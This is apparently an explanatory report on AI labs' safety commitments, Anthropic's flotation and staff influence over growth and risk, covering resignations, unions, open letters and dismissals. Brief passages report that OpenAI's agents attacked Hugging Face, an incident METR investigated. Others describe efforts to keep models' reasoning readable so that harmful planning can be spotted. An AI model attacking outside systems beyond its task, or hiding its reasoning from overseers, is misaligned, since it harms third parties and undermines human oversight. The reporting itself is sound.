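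Using a driving analogy, Amodei told CNBC that AI had made it possible to go 200 miles per hour instead of 60, and that Anthropic was choosing something like 90 and using the rest of the gain to build its models "in the right way". That would be a 50% increase in speed, but the evaluator METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as fast as a year earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times. Amodei's figures were only an illustration, and the company might have gone even faster without restraint. But unless Anthropic publishes how much computing power it spends on safety, outsiders can't tell how much of the gain it gives up.

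### What each company has given up

Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is the best-known case of either company accepting a loss on principle. Anthropic sued the Trump administration over the ban that followed. However, Claude then rose to the top of the app store charts, and Mint noted that outsiders could not tell whether the company had lost revenue overall. The refusal also suited Anthropic's brand strategy, known internally as the "healthy alternative" to its rivals, according to Mint's *The decadelong feud shaping the future of AI*.

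OpenAI can present its spending on free users as a way to share the benefits of AI. But Jenny Xiao, an investor and former OpenAI researcher, told the Financial Times that these users are now the company's main advantage over competitors because they are unlikely to leave. The spending may look like a sacrifice but turn out to be a good investment, and OpenAI's leaders may have expected this.

Sacrifices that the public doesn't hear about are better evidence, because they cannot win customers. Anthropic's costly delay of its first chatbot in 2022 comes close to this, since the public did not know the chatbot existed. However, the evidence for it is mainly Amodei's later account.

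In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy to stop training more capable models beyond a certain level unless it could guarantee that its safety measures were adequate. The company cited competition and a lack of regulation, according to Fortune (2026). Its reasoning is understandable, because if one careful lab stops and the others continue, less careful developers will still build equally dangerous models. But competition was also the reason for having a binding promise, since a lab with no rivals could easily wait.

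The measures therefore give the most mixed results for Anthropic. Its stated purpose and its founders have hardly changed, and it kept its limits on military use even though this angered the US government. But at about the same time it gave up the commitment that would have required the largest sacrifice. OpenAI's changes to its legal form, safety teams and research spending mostly depart from the founders' plan, though the non-profit still appoints the board. OpenAI also paused product work after the Hugging Face attack, which shows that it will sometimes make sacrifices for safety, at least after an accident.

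### The break with former allies

The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a statement called "MisAnthropic" on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. It said "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accused the company of trying to accumulate power in the name of the greater good. According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, the critics argued that Anthropic had used its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public while retreating from earlier commitments. They also alleged that it had tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York, although it publicly supported stronger oversight.

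The signatories included the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, supporters of faster AI progress, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of Anthropic's competitor xAI. The criticism therefore came not only from the safety movement. But Nolan found similar anger within the movement. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told her that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company most likely to "get everyone killed".

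Adler's remark could be true even if Anthropic is no more careless than its rivals. Many of its critics are most afraid of AI that improves itself, and a company with better habits could still be the most dangerous one if it builds such AI first. Anthropic already uses Claude to write most of its code. More than 100 people, including the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, protested outside its headquarters on the day of the flotation.

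Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, made the opposite complaint, objecting that the flotation had made many effective altruists at Anthropic extremely rich. The company told the news agency AFP that it was focused on solving problems and was not driven by any movement or ideology, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei*. Both complaints could be justified, because employees could give their new fortunes to effective altruist causes while the company itself moved away from the movement's views on risk.

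Anthropic replied to Nolan that it remained true to its original vision and had sought to create "a race to the top on safety", by showing that a careful company can succeed and so getting AI companies to compete on safety. On this view, growth and a stock market listing are part of the plan, since a small lab with few customers would put little pressure on its rivals. Amodei also applies pressure through hiring, by asking new recruits to tell the rivals they turned down why they chose Anthropic. After five such conversations, he said, the other company "gets really sick of it" (quoted in Fore, 2026, *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned*).

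*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) credits the company with taking bold stands that required substantial sacrifices, and calls its safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate. The weakest point in Anthropic's reply is its explanation for dropping the promise to stop training. If competitors' behaviour forced that change, they influenced Anthropic more on this question than it influenced them.

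When trading began, Amodei took a firmer line, saying Anthropic would pace its training and take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will not slow down on its own, but it will let independent evaluators work inside the company whether or not other labs do the same. If OpenAI and Google then follow, that will be some evidence for the race to the top, but if Anthropic later drops the evaluators and blames competition again, its critics will have the better case.

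## Can employees change decisions about growth and risk?

If enough researchers left an AI lab, it could not train its next model, whatever its voting rules. This is true even of Anthropic, where shareholders can't outvote the founders. Some observers therefore believe that technical staff have more influence over AI labs than boards or investors do.

### Why researchers may have unusual power

Haydn Belfield, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, made this argument in *Activism by the AI Community* (2020). He defined bargaining power in the standard way, as the ability to inflict losses on the other side if it refuses to agree and to bear one's own losses. AI researchers were strong on both counts, because labs struggled to replace them and they could easily find other well-paid work. Their shared culture, with the same conferences and similar ideas about their responsibilities,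 also made it easier to act together. In a small British survey that Belfield cited, 16 per cent of people in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 per cent of all technology workers.

A venture capitalist made much the same case in Brookings' *Researchers United?* in early 2025. An AI technologist had told the writer that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to build a leading model, though the number had since grown. Later that year, competition for the best researchers pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Curi's *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (2026). But the venture capitalist accepted that a single employee probably couldn't stop a release, and that executives control the budgets.

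How much staff can win depends on what their demands would cost the lab. Suppose each departure costs a lab $20 million in delays and recruitment. If 50 people credibly threaten to leave, the lab would lose less by granting any concession that costs under $1 billion than by letting them go. At least 2,500 people would have to credibly threaten to leave to win a pause that would cost $50 billion. On this reasoning, staff should win cheap concessions far more often than expensive ones.

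Their power may also be temporary. Belfield warned that a growing supply of graduates could weaken it, and that a larger community might be less united. AI is a newer threat, because labs will depend on fewer people if AI agents take over more of the research.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, describes the choice that unhappy employees and customers face. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and press for change, which he called voice. Loyalty to an organisation makes people slower to leave, which gives voice more time to work. Easy exit can weaken voice. Hirschman thought Nigeria's state railway stayed bad partly because the customers who would have complained loudest had switched to lorries.

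Those customers got a better service by leaving, but a researcher who thinks AI may kill everyone is in just as much danger after resigning. Hirschman saw that people may stay in such an organisation because they would still suffer from its decisions if they left.

Pay in shares makes leaving more expensive. The shares usually vest, meaning they become the employee's property in stages. Someone whose $4 million of shares vests evenly over four years gives up $3 million by leaving after one. This can keep people who feel no loyalty to the company, and it gives them a reason to avoid being fired.

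When confidentiality terms prevent former employees from explaining why they left, their departures give the public little to act on. According to Curi, the most sought-after researchers get favourable vesting terms and a good deal of freedom to post their opinions online. Leaving and speaking out are therefore easiest for the people who already have the most power.

### Decisions that staff reversed

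In March 2018 the public learned that Google was working on Project Maven, a US military programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. About 3,000 employees signed an open letter against it in April. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out work on weapons and surveillance. The contract was reportedly worth only about $15 million at first, although managers hoped for much more. Within months staff were protesting against another project, a censored search engine for China. Two of them called this way of stopping bad projects "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole", as Belfield reports.

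The victory didn't last. Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, citing global competition for leadership in AI, according to The Next Web. In spring 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified work for "any lawful government purpose", according to The Decoder. More than 600 employees sent a letter of protest on the day Google signed, too late to affect the negotiations. That was a fifth of the number in 2018, when the company was about half the size. Maven continued without Google and has reportedly helped to choose targets in the Iran war, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*.

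Some DeepMind staff in London have since turned to trade unions. One told The National that managers had ignored petitions with hundreds of signatures (*Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military*, 2026). In May, 98 per cent of the Communication Workers Union members at DeepMind who voted backed a request for recognition, though this was not a vote of all staff. They want an end to Israeli and US military use of Google's AI, an independent ethics body and a right to refuse projects on moral grounds. Some have considered "research strikes", in which they would stop improving Gemini.

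Two unions asked a government committee in November to trigger a ballot after talks with Google failed, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). DeepMind said it had acted in good faith throughout. By December about 1,200 people were due to vote, as Steinhorn reported in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026). But UK law limits unions' influence to matters such as working conditions, according to Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026). A right to refuse projects might count as a working condition, but a ban on military customers probably would not.

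The most dramatic reversal came at OpenAI, whose board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. About 95 per cent of the staff then signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Microsoft had offered them all jobs, so they risked little by threatening to leave. Within five days Altman was back and most of the directors were leaving.

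The staff had power because they threatened to leave together, which would have left the board with almost no company to govern. But they used that power to defend a chief executive against the board, which was supposed to put OpenAI's mission first. The revolt is poor evidence that 95 per cent of the staff wanted OpenAI to take more risks, because there were other reasons to sign the letter. Many employees had money at stake, as the crisis endangered a planned sale of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The board had also explained itself badly, and it is hard to be one of the few who refuse to sign. Even Ilya Sutskever, who had voted as a director to remove Altman, signed it. Four people known for their concern about safety, including Jan Leike and the governance researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, appear not to have signed, and all four had left by the following May.

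Kokotajlo's departure led to another reversal. He said he had given up shares so that he could criticise OpenAI. In May 2024 Vox reported that the company asked departing employees to promise never to disparage it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Altman apologised within days, and OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares, so dropping the terms cost it little money.

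That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wanted AI companies to ban such agreements, let staff report risks anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent body, and protect those who went public when other channels failed. OpenAI had changed its exit terms before the letter appeared, so Kokotajlo's refusal and the press coverage deserve more credit for the change.

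### Campaigns with a disputed effect

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI research. They wrote that competition discouraged any company from slowing down alone, which is why they addressed the government rather than their employers.

The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. Both companies welcomed the statement, according to Gold's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Because managers supported the statement, it isn't evidence that staff can overrule them. It also had far less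 support than the letter for Altman. The OpenAI employee Jasmine Wang guessed that its eventual 1,386 signatories were 8 to 10 per cent of all staff at the leading labs, as Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

Curi's report from October 2026 describes researchers openly opposing their executives' political strategy. Greg Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some of the researchers had criticised. Employees also said they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and a bill on independent audits in California.

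OpenAI told Curi that its policy positions ultimately depended on how fast its technology was advancing. Other people close to the companies said executives were adapting to a public backlash and had concluded that some regulation was inevitable. These explanations are hard to separate from staff pressure because the same security incidents alarmed researchers, voters and executives at once. The California bill is particularly weak evidence of staff influence. According to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*, OpenAI announced its support at about the time the governor's office said he had signed the bill, so the company gave up nothing by agreeing.

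Brockman's donation is a clearer concession, but $25 million is a small sum for a company that pays individual researchers more than that. Neither change required OpenAI to train its models more slowly.

### Resignations in 2026

Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over advertising in February, but her resignation did not stop the advertisements. According to Scripps News, she explained in the New York Times that users had told the chatbot about their medical fears and relationship troubles, and that she feared advertising would give OpenAI a reason to manipulate them.

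Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of OpenAI's robotics team, resigned over its Pentagon contract. She thought that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight, and weapons that kill without human authorisation, "deserved more deliberation than they got", according to NPR's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal*. OpenAI replied that the agreement ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. These were almost the same limits Kalinowski had named, but she objected that OpenAI had announced the deal before defining them properly. Because she resigned after the announcement, her resignation could not bring about the deliberation she had wanted beforehand.

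Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September reached a much larger audience. His posts on X reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Coxon argued that the labs' safety work was inadequate under such competitive pressure, though he did not call it fake, and that private companies should not decide alone whether to build superintelligence, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). He had worked at OpenAI from 2023 until July 2026, according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*, so he spent only about two months at Anthropic.

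Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and kept his job. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and said the company had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. Two more safety researchers, Joe Benton of Anthropic and Josh Engels of Google, resigned that week, according to Mint's *‘They want to slow down’*.

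The Straits Times reported that politicians responded more widely to Coxon than to earlier warnings from lab staff. Members of both parties called for new rules, though Congress had passed none by early December. Some of the changes that followed his resignation had begun before it. California's audit bill was signed into law the day after he resigned, but the legislature had already passed it. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that Altman and Dario Amodei endorsed slower development after the resignation. Altman, however, had already spoken in July of a need to "pace" it. Coxon drew more people's attention, but neither Altman's nor Amodei's company stopped building more capable models.

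### Three dismissals at OpenAI

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator examining the incident, and had complained internally that METR might not get enough access.

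Balesni was campaigning to keep models' reasoning readable. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which helps people notice when a model is planning something harmful. He and some colleagues wanted AI companies to agree not to build models that hide these steps.

OpenAI suspected the three of leaking details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher working with METR on the investigation. According to The Wall Street Journal, security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had sent Greenblatt disappearing messages. OpenAI said the three had broken clear rules on sensitive information. According to ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), it also said that the breach of trust went beyond what they had made public, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

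All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company and say they never received a written explanation. Korbak said OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said, as quoted in Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). Balesni said he had permission to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt. Wang said OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. She said she had needed the access for recruiting and had asked the company to remove it. OpenAI told the Journal that the access itself was not the problem. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to the press.

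Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. Disappearing messages might hide a leak, but they are also a common security precaution. The researchers could have broken a rule and still been treated more harshly because they were critics. OpenAI had dismissed two other researchers over alleged leaks in April 2024, at least one of them from its Superalignment team, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. That might suggest a pattern of retaliation, but even a fairly enforced secrecy rule would probably catch safety researchers more often, because they talk to outside organisations more than most of their colleagues do.

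Even if the dismissals were justified, they could silence other staff. Employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't tell which conversations are safe, so they may avoid them all. Korbak said former colleagues had become afraid to talk to outside groups or raise concerns. He wants companies to write clear rules for dealing with auditors. Anthropic has partly done this by telling staff to share information with METR except in listed categories, such as the design of its models.

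OpenAI moved towards some of the researchers' aims after their dismissal. It agreed that companies should commit to keeping models' reasoning open to inspection, and promised to place outside assessors inside the company. Later in October it announced that it had tried this with METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, though METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings. The company may have planned all this anyway.

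### Does leaving help?

Each resignation can make the next objection easier to ignore, as with Hirschman's railway. By May 2024, eight people known for their concerns about safety had recently left OpenAI, according to Transformer. Only three of the ten contributors to a December 2023 safety-grants announcement, not counting administrative and communications staff, were still there. People who resign one by one also have less leverage, because a lab can replace 50 researchers who leave over two years but might have to stop a training run if they all left in the same week.

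The usual reply is that critics can do more good outside the company, where they can inform the public and lawmakers. Coxon, Kokotajlo and the former DeepMind researcher Alex Turner testified to New York City Council in October, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. People also have good reason to take a warning more seriously when someone has given up a well-paid job to make it. But Hubinger's public agreement gave outsiders much the same information while keeping a critic inside the company, which is possible at least while Anthropic tolerates such remarks.

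Coxon's case shows how much those who leave can depend on those who stay. He told the Journal that METR's report on the Hugging Face attack had shocked him, and he resigned days after it appeared. Korbak had worked on that investigation from inside OpenAI. If everyone with Korbak's concerns had already resigned, METR might have learned less, and Coxon would have had less reason to speak out. Former employees also need colleagues who are still inside the labs, because their own knowledge goes out of date as the labs replace their models.

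New York's council is considering making it less costly to speak out by giving whistleblowers part of any fine that an AI company pays as a result of their report. The reward might still be too small. For example, 30 per cent of California's maximum fine of $1 million would be $300,000, and an employee with $3 million in unvested shares would be risking ten times as much.
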